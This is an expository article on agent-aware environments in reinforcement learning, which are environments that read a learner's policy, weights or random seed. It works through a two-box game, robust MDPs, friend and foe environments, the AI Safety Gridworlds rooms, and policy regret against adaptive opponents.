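# Agent-Aware Environments in Reinforcement Learning: Games That Observe the Learner and Respond to It

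## What does it mean for an environment to observe the learner?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program to make sequences of decisions through trial and error. The program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*, which might be a video game, a simulated road, a market or another player. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers the field from small control problems to communication networks, drones and the training of language models that reason.

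In the standard account, the environment reacts only to what the agent does. An *agent-aware environment* also reacts to something about the agent itself: the rule it uses to pick actions, the numbers stored inside it, how far its training has progressed, or which agent it is. Saying that the environment "observes" or "knows" a fact means only that the fact is an input to whatever produces the response. The response may come from a person, a rival program or a few lines of simulator code.

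*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives two everyday examples of environments that observe the learner: human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style, and users who adapt to the known behaviour of a recommendation system. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) uses taxation as an example. A household that moves to another state because of tax rates is responding to the government's rule, and may move before the government has collected any tax from it.

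### The reinforcement learning loop

An agent and its environment take turns. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's *state*, such as the position of the pieces in a game or a picture from a camera, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a new observation and a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An *episode* is a run from a starting state to an end. One game of chess is an episode, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a conversation with a chatbot as another example.

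The agent aims for a high total reward over the episode, which can mean giving up immediate reward. Many methods therefore keep *value estimates*, predictions of how much reward will follow from a given state or action. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86.

The *learning algorithm* improves a policy by using recent experience to adjust the policy's parameters (the weights, if the policy is a neural network). Murphy describes three processes that run at once: changes in the environment's state, in the agent's internal picture of its situation, and, more slowly, in the policy's parameters. The agent and the learning algorithm together make up the *learner*. Its *training state* is everything that determines how it will act and update next: the weights or table of values, the exploration rate (how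 often it tries something at random), the optimiser's internal state, and the step count.

Developers usually separate *training*, when the learner's parameters change, from *deployment*, when they mostly stay fixed. An environment may observe the learner at either stage. It can study a finished policy during deployment, while during training it can study both the changing policy and the process that updates it.

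### A game with two boxes

A very small game can illustrate most of the subject. The environment hides a reward of 1 in one of two boxes, A or B, and leaves the other empty. The agent cannot see where the reward is. It opens one box and keeps what it finds, which ends the episode. The environment then hides a new reward for the next episode.

Write *p* for the probability that the agent opens box A, and *q* for the probability that the environment puts the reward there. The agent's policy is just the number *p*. If the two draws are independent, the agent's expected reward in a round is

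*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The environment always places the reward before the agent opens a box, but the information it has at that moment varies between versions of the game. In the simplest version it has none, and *q* is a constant. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) uses a 40/60 split between the two places as its baseline. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), the environment predicts the agent's next choice from an average of its past choices, with more weight on recent rounds. An environment with more access could set *q* according to *p* itself. With still more access, it could have the outcome of the agent's random draw, and therefore which box the agent is about to open. The draws would then no longer be independent, and the formula above would fail. The information an environment has doesn't determine whether it helps or hurts the agent, since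 a friendly environment and a hostile one can have access to the same information.

A simple learner for this game keeps one value estimate per box. After opening a box it moves that box's estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward it found:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

This is Q-learning, a standard algorithm, simplified for episodes with a single decision. The learner usually opens the box with the higher estimate, but with a small probability it picks a box at random to keep exploring.

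Suppose two such learners have α = 0.1 and the same exploration rate. The first values box A at 0.51 and box B at 0.50, while the second values A at 0.90 and B at 0.10. Their policies are identical because both favour A and explore equally often. If each opens A once and finds nothing, the first learner's estimate for A falls to 0.459, below its estimate for B, so it switches to favouring B. The second learner's estimate for A falls to 0.81, so it still favours A. An environment that observes only the policies cannot tell the two learners apart, but one that observes their value estimates can predict that a single empty box will make the first learner switch.

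### The extra argument

The formal difference is one more input to a function. In the formulation of *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the environment draws its next observation from a distribution that depends on the history so far and on the agent's latest action. With the reward counted as part of the observation, that reads:

next observation ~ E(history, action).

An ordinary environment, in the sense meant here, can have arbitrarily complicated inner workings. It can penalise a move from a thousand steps ago, or fit a statistical model to the agent's habits and exploit them, as long as everything it uses has come through the normal channel of actions and observations. Much of the theory assumes a narrower kind of environment, the *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*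 (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) singles out the key assumption of this model, that the probabilities behind transitions and rewards do not change over time.

An agent-aware environment takes a further argument:

next observation ~ E(history, action, view of the agent).

An environment that observes the learner may see its current policy, its whole training state, or only its name. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues) represents this by changing the environment from μ(history) to μ(π, history), where π is the agent.

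If the agent, including its learning algorithm, is fixed, the new argument π is constant and the environment's response depends only on the history. The record of a single run therefore can't show whether the environment is agent-aware. The difference appears when another agent replaces the first, because an agent-aware environment can give different rewards to two agents that would act identically in every situation that arises.

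Such an environment may look unstable to the learner. Each update changes the policy, which changes what the environment observes and, in turn, the rewards. A learner designed for fixed probabilities then faces probabilities that change because it is improving.

Authors use the word "policy" for two different objects. For Nguyen-Tang and Arora, it is the rule that the learner follows during one episode. Their opponent sees the learner's rules for every episode up to and including the current one, and responds with a rule of its own. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats an agent as a single function from its entire history to its next action, so all the learning happens inside that function, and it draws no real distinction between agent and policy. The π of Alexander and colleagues is also a function of this kind, so an environment that has π can work out how the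 agent would behave after any experience, as well as what its current rule is. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues separate the two objects with a "policy generating function", which takes a history and returns a policy. Below, "policy" means the current rule.

### Levels of access

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the agent and the environment cannot look inside each other. Leike and colleagues call this assumption "dualistic" and argue that it does not hold in the real world, where the agent is a program on a computer and the computer is part of the environment. How much of the agent an environment can observe then depends on who runs the environment and where.

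| What the environment sees | What it can do with it | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions | Predict from habit | Any opponent or website that keeps a log |
| Identity of the agent | Apply what others have learned about the same agent | A website that recognises AI visitors; a regular rival |
| Current policy | Compute the probability of each next action | Anyone to whom the agent must announce its strategy |
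| Queries, or a running copy | Test how the agent would act in situations that have not arisen | A customer of the same commercial model; a developer's test bench |
| Weights and training state | Compute the policy and predict the next update | The operator of the training machines; an insider |
| Random seed | Predict the exact action, given the policy | Whoever controls the random number generator |

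The order runs roughly from information that any agent reveals to information that normally stays internal, but it is not strict, because an agent's identity can reveal several of the other items. If a model's weights are public, an opponent that knows which model it faces can download and run a copy, though the copy will lack the original's memory of the current task. An observer can also infer the policy from past actions, as long as the policy doesn't change. Someone who has watched an agent with a constant *p* play a thousand rounds of the box game knows *p* to within about three percentage points, but if the agent is a learner that keeps changing *p*, the older rounds are misleading.

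An environment that can query the agent can determine what its present policy does in a chosen situation, and one that can also train a copy of the agent can determine how the agent would change. In the software that Alexander and colleagues published, the environment receives the agent's program, makes fresh copies and trains them on experiences that the real agent never had. One of their environments rewards the agent for acting as it would with half its actual learning rate.

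The seed comes last because computers draw "random" numbers from a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed. An opponent with both the weights and the state of that procedure can compute the agent's next action exactly. With the weights alone, it can compute only probabilities, and the seed alone is of very little use. *Private randomness*, meaning draws that the environment cannot see before it responds, is therefore the one thing that an otherwise fully exposed agent may still keep hidden. The opponent in Nguyen-Tang and Arora responds to the learner's policy without seeing these draws.

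Security researchers describe what an attacker can observe in coarser terms. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude along the machine learning pipeline, defines a *white-box* attacker as one who knows the model's architecture, parameters and training process. A *gray-box* attacker knows the architecture and training configuration but not the parameters, and a *black-box* attacker knows none of these. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "gray-box" more loosely for everything between the extremes. These labels do not correspond neatly to the table, since "black-box" can cover both an opponent with a log of past actions and one who can query the agent at will. Similarly, "white-box" can cover both an attacker with a snapshot of the finished weights and one who watches the weights change during training.

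An attacker with a low level of access can also gain part of what a higher level would provide. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a black-box attacker trains a substitute agent to approximate the target and develops the attack on the substitute, even if the target learned by a different algorithm. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a substitute from scratch requires access to the original training environment, while imitation requires either records of the target's observations and actions or permission to query it.

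### Reading the learner and changing it

Observing the inside of an agent is different from altering it, and NIST lists the two separately, as attacker knowledge and attacker capabilities. Knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, while capabilities include control over training data, model parameters, test inputs and source code. NIST puts the random number generator under source code. An attacker might replace the generator, which is control, or only read its seed, which is observation.

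Another environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* overwrites part of the learner's training state without needing to observe any of it. On its way to gold worth 50, the agent can drink whisky for an extra reward of 5. Drinking it sets the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent then moves mostly at random and has trouble reaching the gold. By contrast, a box game in which the environment sees *p* involves observing the learner without overwriting any part of it.

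Observing a learner and modifying it are harder to separate during training, because every environment changes the learner through the rewards and observations it learns from. An environment that sees the wavering learner's value estimates can reverse the learner's preference by leaving box A empty for one round. The learner's own algorithm makes the change, and the environment never touches the weights. Observation therefore lets the environment steer the learner through ordinary rewards. An attacker who meets the agent only after training cannot steer a frozen policy this way and has to work with what the agent already does.

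### One subject, many names

"Agent-aware environment" is a description, not an established term, and no single term has become standard. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues found that research on opponents that adapt was already scattered across game theory, reinforcement learning and bandit theory (the study of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts), with different unstated assumptions in each field.

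In online learning theory, an environment that responds to the learner is usually called an *adaptive adversary*, as opposed to an *oblivious* one, which fixes all its moves in advance. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) gives a current version, in which the opponent's behaviour is a fixed function of the learner's last few policies. A close relative in economics is the Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Work closer to decision theory uses the terms *Newcomblike decision processes*, named after a puzzle about a predictor, and *extended environments*, a more general class from Alexander and colleagues. Aryal and colleagues use the term *policy-dependent environments*. Ortega and Legg describe *reactive* environments, which have information about the agent's "private strategy" from past experience or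 from "spying". In *performative reinforcement learning*, deploying a policy changes the conditions it will meet. Security research addresses the same concerns under the names *white-box attacks*, *data poisoning* when the attacker is present during training, and *fingerprinting* when the aim is to identify an agent from its traces.

The word "adaptive" can mislead readers who move between these fields because its meaning varies. *SoK* criticises machine learning papers for applying it to an attacker who knows the defences in place, which security researchers already assume. Learning theorists use it for an opponent that responds to the learner's actions or policies, but only a response to policies makes an environment agent-aware. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It adapts to the other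 player but is still an ordinary environment, because it uses only past actions.

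## How does it differ from a random or a worst-case environment?

An environment that reads the agent's policy resembles two older and better understood kinds. A random environment draws its responses from fixed odds, while a worst-case analysis has the agent plan for the worst response it could meet. The worst-case comparison is harder because the two do not differ for a single decision against a hostile environment. Both comparisons depend on who commits first and what the other side knows when it responds. The box game is small enough to work through every version.

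### The box game against different opponents

Suppose the environment puts the reward in box A 40% of the time and in box B 60% of the time, whatever the agent is like. An agent that opens A with probability *p* then earns 0.6 − 0.2*p* on average, so it should always open B, which earns 0.6. It may need some rounds to find out which box is better, but its choices in those rounds don't change the odds. Once it knows the odds, it has no reason to randomise.

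An adversary that reads the policy places the reward after the agent has set *p*. It chooses the box the agent is less likely to open, so the agent earns the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* on average. Always opening B now earns nothing. The agent's best policy is to flip a fair coin, which earns 0.5 on average wherever the adversary puts the reward.

If the foe also reads the random draw, randomizing no longer helps the agent. The foe knows which box the agent is about to open and fills the other one, so the agent earns 0 under every policy. A friend that reads only the policy fills the box the agent is more likely to open, so the agent earns on average the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is 1 if it always opens the same box. A friend that also reads the draw fills the box the agent is about to open, so the agent earns 1 under every policy.

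An oblivious adversary has to write its list of placements before the first round, but it may know the learner's program. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that for a learner that never randomises, an oblivious adversary is as dangerous as an adaptive one, because it can work out in advance how the learner will respond to any input. In the box game, the adversary would simulate the learner and fill the box that the learner is going to leave shut in each round, so the learner would earn 0 every round. One of the two boxes must hold the reward in at least half the rounds, so an agent that always opened that box would have earned an average of at least 0.5 per round on the same list.

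This is the simplest case of the general result that no deterministic learner can make its average shortfall per round shrink towards zero against an adaptive adversary. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses this result to justify a randomised learner. A learner that flips a fair coin, by contrast, earns an average of 0.5 per round on any list.

### Planning for the worst

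A *robust Markov decision process* starts from ignorance and needs no real enemy. An engineer has estimated the environment's probabilities from limited data and wants a policy that holds up under every set of probabilities the data allow. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem as

max over policies π of ( min over dynamics *P* in the set 𝒫 of *R*(π, *P*) ),

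where *R* is the expected total reward and 𝒫, the *uncertainty set*, contains all the dynamics that the engineer considers plausible. Researchers often describe the inner minimum as the move of an adversary called "nature". Some developers make that adversary real during training, to produce a sturdier agent.

The agent's best strategy depends on the size of the set. Suppose the data put the reward in box A 40% of the time, give or take five points. An agent that always opens B does worst when the figure is 45%, and it still averages 0.55, so it has no reason to randomise. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, the agent must solve max over *p* of min{*p*, 1 − *p*}, where *p* is its probability of opening A. The solution is a fair coin, which guarantees 0.5 on average. Grand-Clément uses this problem as a running example.

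The policy-reading foe poses exactly the same problem. The minimum sits inside the maximum, so the planner finds the worst *q* separately for each *p*, as if nature had read the policy before choosing. For one zero-sum decision, where the environment gains whatever the agent loses, a worst-case planner has therefore already prepared for a foe that reads its policy. Even if the environment is not hostile, the agent gets at least the worst-case figure under any rule connecting the policy to the odds, provided that the odds stay inside the set and the environment does not know the agent's random draw.

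The foe also gains nothing by reading the policy of an agent that plays well. Suppose the foe had to announce *q* first. The agent would open the likelier box and earn the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, so the foe would choose ½, and the agent would again earn 0.5. This is an instance of the minimax theorem of game theory. The result requires both sides to be able to randomise. If each had to name a single box, whoever moved second would always win, so the agent would earn 0 if it moved first and 1 if it moved second. Grand-Clément proves that the order also doesn't matter in problems with many steps, if nature chooses separately in each state and any mixture of its options is also an option.

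| Opponent | What comes first | What the opponent has when it places the reward | Most the agent can secure per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds, 40/60 | The odds | Nothing about the agent | 0.6 |
| Oblivious adversary | The whole list of placements | At most the learner's program | 0.5 |
| Nature in a robust plan, all odds allowed | The policy | The policy | 0.5 |
| Policy-reading foe | The policy | The policy, without the draw | 0.5 |
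| Draw-reading foe | The choice of box | The policy and the draw | 0 |
| Policy-reading friend | The policy | The policy, without the draw | 1 |

### Where the worst case stops being enough

Worst-case planning protects the agent only if the planner is right about what nature sees (the table's fifth row), and the planner's model may not make this clear. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) give an example with two actions in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Nature picks a number between 0.1 and 0.9 that governs what happens after either action. A high number hurts the agent after the first action, and a low number hurts it after the second. If nature sees the action before picking, it can always choose the harmful extreme, and the agent's expected reward is 55. If nature has to pick without seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the expected reward is 75. According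 to the survey, papers often don't state whether they assume nature sees the agent's last action before choosing.

The assumption also determines what kind of policy the agent needs. If nature responds after seeing the action, the players take turns, and for convex uncertainty sets some deterministic policy does as well as any other. If nature sees only the current state, the two sides in effect move at the same time, and the best policy may have to randomise, which helps only while the random choice stays hidden from nature.

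Randomizing once is not enough against an adaptive adversary, which in the usual definition knows the results of the learner's past draws but not the current one. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* analyses a learner that adds random noise to its score for each option and then picks the option with the best noisy score. If the learner draws the noise only at the start, an adversary that sees its decisions may eventually work out the noise and force heavy losses. If it draws fresh noise in every round, the guarantees against an oblivious adversary also hold against an adaptive one. In the box game, an agent that chooses a box with a single coin toss and then sticks to it earns 0.5 on average in the first round, but an adversary that records its choices can hold it to zero from the second round on.

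Repetition creates a second difference. In the basic robust Markov decision process, nature chooses the dynamics once and must keep them, while the agent may change its behaviour as it learns. Suppose the box game lasts ten rounds and nature has only two options, the reward always in A or always in B. The agent can open a box at random in round one, see whether the reward was there, and know where to look from then on, for an expected reward of 9.5 out of 10. This plan fails if nature may also choose permanent 50/50 odds, because then there is nothing to learn. The plan also fails against an opponent that reads the agent's current rule before each round. After round one the agent's choice is predictable, so the opponent always puts the reward in the other box, and the agent's expected reward is 0.5 out of 10. Flipping a coin in every round would give an expected reward of 5 against either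 opponent. Grand-Clément concludes more generally that learning from the past has no value in the worst case if nature can change the dynamics at every step.

An adversarial nature gains nothing by varying against an agent whose policy never changes, but an agent that faces a fixed nature can gain by changing its policy. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a 2005 analysis by Iyengar that attributes this asymmetry to the adversary playing second.

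Most learners do not compute a worst-case plan. The Q-learner from the box game, with an exploration rate of 10%, opens its favourite box 95% of the time and the other box 5% of the time. An opponent that reads this policy fills the other box, so the learner earns 0.05 per round. Each time the learner finds its favourite empty, it lowers its estimate for that box, until it switches to the other one and the opponent switches too. Every policy the learner passes through is nearly deterministic, so it never reaches the coin flip, which would earn ten times as much. A minimum over a fixed set of odds gives the reward that one policy is sure to earn, but it does not describe how an opponent responds to a series of policies. For that, theorists use *policy regret*, which takes into account how the opponent would have responded had the learner played differently.

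The third difference is that an agent-aware environment can be friendly. An agent that flips a coin because it expects the worst earns 0.5 from a friend that reads its policy, when it could have earned 1 by always picking the same box. Suilen and colleagues describe an optimistic version of the robust problem that replaces the inner minimum with a maximum, as if nature were on the agent's side. In that version the agent should always pick the same box, which is right with a friend but earns 0 from a foe. Neither the worst-case nor the optimistic calculation shows whether the agent faces a friend or a foe.

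### Degrees of friendship

Ortega and Legg put friends, foes and indifferent environments on a single scale. Both players have a *baseline* strategy, the one they would use if they had no information about each other, and both pay for moving away from it. The game then has one objective:

*J* = expected reward − (1/α) × *D*(agent) − (1/β) × *D*(environment).

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a player's actual strategy and its baseline, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the player stays at the baseline. The agent always tries to maximize *J*. The parameter α sets how freely the agent can react, and when α = 0 the agent must play its baseline strategy.

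The sign of β determines whether the environment helps or opposes the learner. With a positive β, the environment also makes *J* large, and the last term is an ordinary penalty for leaving its baseline. With a negative β, the environment makes *J* small, but leaving the baseline adds to *J* through the last term, so an opposing environment is penalized too. The penalty weakens as β grows in size. When β is near zero, 1/β is so large that the environment hardly moves, while a large β of either sign lets it place the reward almost freely.

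For a given agent, the environment's best response has a simple form. The probability of putting the reward in a box is proportional to

baseline probability of the box × exp(β × probability that the agent opens it).

With the 40/60 baseline and β = −1, if the agent is certain to open A, the weight of A falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.368 = 0.147, while the weight of B stays at 0.6. The reward is then in A with probability 0.147/0.747, so the agent earns about 0.20 on average. By the same calculation, an agent that is certain to open B earns 0.36. An agent that uses a fixed rule to open each box in half the rounds earns the average of the two.

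Ortega and Legg simulated four such environments for 1,000 rounds each. One agent flipped a fair coin in every round, and another opened the first box 500 times and then the second 500 times. The formula gives these expected rewards:

| β | Kind of environment | Always A | Always B | Half each, by a fixed rule | Fair coin every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Indifferent | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
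| 1 | Friend | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| −1 | Foe | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| −2 | Stronger foe | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Over the whole run, the agents in the last two columns open each box equally often. One of them still earns more than five times as much from the friend as from the stronger foe, while the other, which flips a coin, earns the same from every environment. The coin-flipper's policy gives both boxes the same probability, so the two exponentials are equal and cancel, and the reward stays at 40/60. Flipping a coin protects the agent from a foe, but it also prevents the agent from finding out that it is dealing with a friend.

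The fair coin isn't quite the best reply to a weak opponent, either. Against β = −1, an agent that opens B 60% of the time earns about 0.51, because the opponent can't fully cancel its own bias towards B. The gain is tiny, but it shows that an agent gives up some reward by planning against an all-powerful opponent when the actual one has limits.

Randomising helps against a hostile environment for a geometric reason. For any fixed placement of the reward, the agent's expected reward is a straight line in *p*. A foe that reads the policy chooses the placement with the lowest line at each *p*, so the agent's expected reward forms a roof shape, which peaks at *p* = ½ in the box game. A friend chooses the highest line instead, which produces a valley whose best points are at the ends, where the agent is completely predictable. Penalties for deviation smooth these shapes, but a foe still favours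 randomising and a friend still favours predictability.

A friendly environment can make an erratic action the best one. In a second experiment, Ortega and Legg used four arms whose average payoffs rose from −0.2 to 0.2 while their spread fell, so that the best arm on average was also the steadiest. An agent with a high α mostly pulled that arm when β was near zero. As the environment became hostile, the agent divided its pulls among several arms. As it became friendly, the agent settled on a single arm, and when the environment was friendly enough, that arm was an erratic one with a lower average. A wide distribution is easier to shift by a given amount than a narrow one, so a friendly environment can raise an erratic arm's payoff more, and an agent that ranked the arms by their ordinary averages would have chosen the wrong one in the strongly friendly case.

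The scale models a single round and assumes that both sides know the baseline and β, which an agent would have to estimate in practice. To test whether an environment "spies" on the policy at all, Ortega and Legg suggest checking whether the environment's move still depends on the policy once the agent's action is known. In the box game, an agent could choose in each round between a policy that opens A 90% of the time and one that opens A 10% of the time, then look only at the rounds in which it opened A. With fixed odds, the reward is in A equally often under both policies. If an all-powerful foe reads the chosen policy, the reward is never in A under the first policy and always in A under the second.

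The agent must choose afresh in each round, because an environment that only extrapolates from past actions would also seem to track a policy that stayed the same for long. One drawback of the test is that the agent has to play policies it does not consider best. The test can also miss an opponent that knows only that the agent alternates between the two policies, since their average is a fair coin.

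### The friend-or-foe rooms

Leike and colleagues had already used the box game to test learning agents in 2017, building it into their gridworlds as three rooms. In the white room, the environment places the reward at random. In the green room, a friend places the reward in the box it expects the agent to choose, and in the red room, a foe places it in the box it thinks the agent is least likely to choose. Both predict the agent's choice from a running average of its past choices, a smoothed version of an old game-theoretic method called *fictitious play*.

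Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, separately in each room. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and takes the best, apart from some random exploration. A2C directly learns the probability of taking each action. Both did well with the friend, where the agent only has to pick a box and keep choosing it, and Rainbow also did well on most runs in the random room.

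The two agents performed differently against the foe. Rainbow cannot learn a randomised policy, so it learned to walk upwards into a wall and stay there until a random exploratory move carried it left or right. This worked tolerably while exploration was frequent, but the training schedule lowered the exploration rate from 1 to 0.01 over 900,000 steps, and by the end the agent was almost deterministic and did poorly. A2C settled on a randomised policy and came close to the best possible result in all three rooms.

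The published result slightly overstates A2C's performance. Leike and colleagues ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, partly because A2C sometimes suffered an "entropy collapse", in which a policy loses its randomness. That failure hurts performance against a foe, so the published averages come from the runs least likely to have had it.

The friend and the foe in these rooms respond to the agent's past actions and do not read its policy, so strictly speaking they are ordinary environments. This gives the foe a weakness that a policy-reading foe would not have. An agent with memory could keep the same running average of its choices that the foe keeps, work out which box the foe considers least likely, and find the reward there every time. The two tested agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so Leike and colleagues compared them with the best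 policy that never changes, which against this foe is to choose each box with equal probability.

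## How well can a learner do against an opponent that responds to its policies?

Learning theorists judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it earned than the best fixed policy would have earned from the start. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes *T*, because its average shortfall per episode then shrinks towards zero. Regret of √*T*, for example, means an average shortfall of 0.01 after 10,000 episodes and 0.001 after a million. If the opponent responds to the learner's policies, there are two ways to calculate what a fixed policy would have earned, and they can give completely different answers.

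### Two definitions of regret

In the setting of Nguyen-Tang and Arora, the learner uses the policies π₁, π₂, …, π_T, one per episode. The opponent's policy in episode *t* is *f*_t(π₁, …, π_t), where *f*_t is its response function for that episode. The opponent has unlimited computing power and fixes all these functions before the first episode. The learner's expected reward in an episode is *V*(π, μ) when it follows π and the opponent follows μ.

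*External regret* holds the opponent's actual policies fixed and changes only the learner's:

*R*(*T*) = max over π of Σ_t [ *V*(π, *f*_t(π₁, …, π_t)) − *V*(π_t, *f*_t(π₁, …, π_t)) ].

*Policy regret* uses the responses the opponent would have given if the learner had followed π in every episode:

*PR*(*T*) = max over π of Σ_t [ *V*(π, *f*_t(π, …, π)) − *V*(π_t, *f*_t(π₁, …, π_t)) ].

The two are equal for an oblivious opponent.

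External regret and policy regret can differ, for example, if the opponent in the box game can also leave both boxes empty. In this version, it leaves them empty forever if the learner's first policy is to open A, and otherwise always fills box B. A learner that starts with A earns nothing, but its external regret is zero because no policy could have found a reward in empty boxes. Its policy regret is *T* because a learner that had opened B from the start would have earned 1 in every episode.

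A learner can also have zero policy regret but high external regret. Suppose the foe that reads the policy and fills the less likely box chooses A whenever the two are equally likely. A learner that flips a fair coin earns 0.5 per episode, the most any fixed policy can get from this foe, so its policy regret is zero. But the reward was in A every time, so its external regret is *T*/2. External regret is calculated as though the foe would have kept filling A even if the learner had always opened it. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), external regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent is adaptive.

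A learner that aims for low external regret can end up worse off. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who always defect earn 0.2 each per round, while two who use tit-for-tat cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 each. The tit-for-tat players' external regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting against the other player's recorded cooperation would have earned more each round, and external regret is calculated without the retaliation that would follow. If both players instead minimise external regret, their average play converges to mutual defection.

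### An opponent that never forgets

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's first theorem is that for any learner, some game and opponent make policy regret grow in proportion to *T*. The proof generalises the opponent with the grudge. The learner knows nothing about the opponent or the game before the first episode, so neither can influence its first policy. Suppose the learner plays its most likely first policy with probability *p*. The proof uses an opponent that plays a harmful policy for ever if it sees this first choice, and a harmless one if it sees any other. With probability *p*, the learner then loses a constant amount in every episode and cannot recover it later.

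A learner could make *p* small by choosing its first policy at random from a large set, but the construction can be changed so that the opponent favours only one first policy and punishes all the others. If the learner has *N* policies, it plays at least one of them first with probability 1/*N* or less. An opponent that favours this policy punishes the learner for ever with probability at least 1 − 1/*N*.

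Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) showed in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unbounded memory. Few real opponents have unbounded memory, although a service that permanently bans a customer after one violation comes close.

### Limited memory

An opponent is *m-memory bounded* if it responds only to the learner's last *m* policies, including the current one. With *m* = 1 it responds only to the current policy, and with *m* = 0 it ignores the learner.

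In bandit problems, learning is possible if the opponent's memory is bounded. Arora and colleagues give a general way to convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with sublinear policy regret. The learner repeats one action for a block of τ > *m* episodes and treats the block as one round of the ordinary algorithm. Only the first *m* − 1 episodes of each block reflect the opponent's reaction to actions from earlier blocks.

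With this method, an ordinary algorithm whose regret is √*n* after *n* rounds plays *T*/τ rounds that each count τ times, so its regret becomes τ√(*T*/τ) = √(τ*T*). The unsettled episodes at the start of each block add at most *mT*/τ. For a fixed *m*, blocks of about *T*^(1/3) episodes balance the two terms, and the total regret is of order *T*^(2/3). This is worse than √*T* but sublinear, and a lower bound from 2014 rules out a better rate for bandits in general.

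Markov games, where each episode has several steps and the moves of both players determine the next state, are harder. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's second theorem shows that a bounded memory is not enough there, even with *m* = 0. For any numbers *S*, *A* and *L*, there is a game with *SA* + *S* states, *A* actions for the learner and 2*S* for the opponent, and an oblivious opponent with at least *L* policies to choose from, such that

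*PR*(*T*) = Ω(√(*T* (*SA*/*L*)^*L*)).

The symbol Ω means the regret grows at least this fast, up to a constant factor. If *S* and *L* both equal the episode length *H*, the bound becomes √(*T* × *A*^*H*). With two actions and 20 steps, *A*^*H* is about a million. To reach a given average shortfall, the learner then needs roughly a million times as many episodes as it would with regret of √*T*.

The proof relies on an earlier result about tasks with a hidden variant. Each episode of such a task uses one of *L* versions, chosen at random, and the learner doesn't know which. An opponent can imitate this by switching among *L* policies, since its moves help determine the next state. If a random sequence of versions causes a certain average regret, at least one specific sequence must cause at least that much, and an oblivious opponent can play the corresponding policies as a fixed list. The difficulty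 here comes from the opponent's arbitrary changes between episodes, which don't require it to observe the learner's policy.

External regret faces the same obstacle. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, wanted learners that exploit weak opponents as well as withstand strong ones. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock for half the games and paper for the rest, a learner that plays the three moves at random breaks even on average, while one that always plays paper wins the first half and draws the second. But in Markov games, if the learner sees only the opponent's actions, external regret over *K* episodes can be of order min{*K*, 2^*H*}. This holds even when the numbers of states and actions are constant and the opponent never changes its policy, if that policy can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

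A learner can do better if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, because the learner can then estimate how every alternative policy would have done against the revealed one. Liu, Wang and Jin use an algorithm that keeps a weight for each alternative and shifts weight towards those that would have done well. Its regret against the best *Markov* policy, meaning one that depends only on the current step and state, is at most √(*H*⁴*S*²*AK*), up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee limits the data the learner needs but not its computing time. Even when the learner knows the rules of the game and the opponent picks from a small known set of policies, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in polynomial time unless NP ⊆ BPP, which most computer scientists think very unlikely.

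Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that revealing the opponent's policies after each episode generally doesn't help with policy regret. The learner sees only how the opponent responded to the policies the learner played, while policy regret also depends on how the opponent would have responded to policies the learner never tried.

### A fixed rule, and the leader's problem

The next condition is that the opponent is *stationary*, meaning that it applies the same function *f* to the learner's last *m* policies in every episode. If *m* = 1, it always responds to policy π with *f*(π).

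This case includes the Stackelberg problem, in which the learner is the leader and a follower picks the response that is best for itself. The follower's choice is a fixed function *f* of the leader's current policy π, so the most the leader can achieve is max over π of *V*(π, *f*(π)), which is the benchmark in policy regret. Minimising policy regret therefore means learning the leader's best policy without knowing the follower's preferences in advance.

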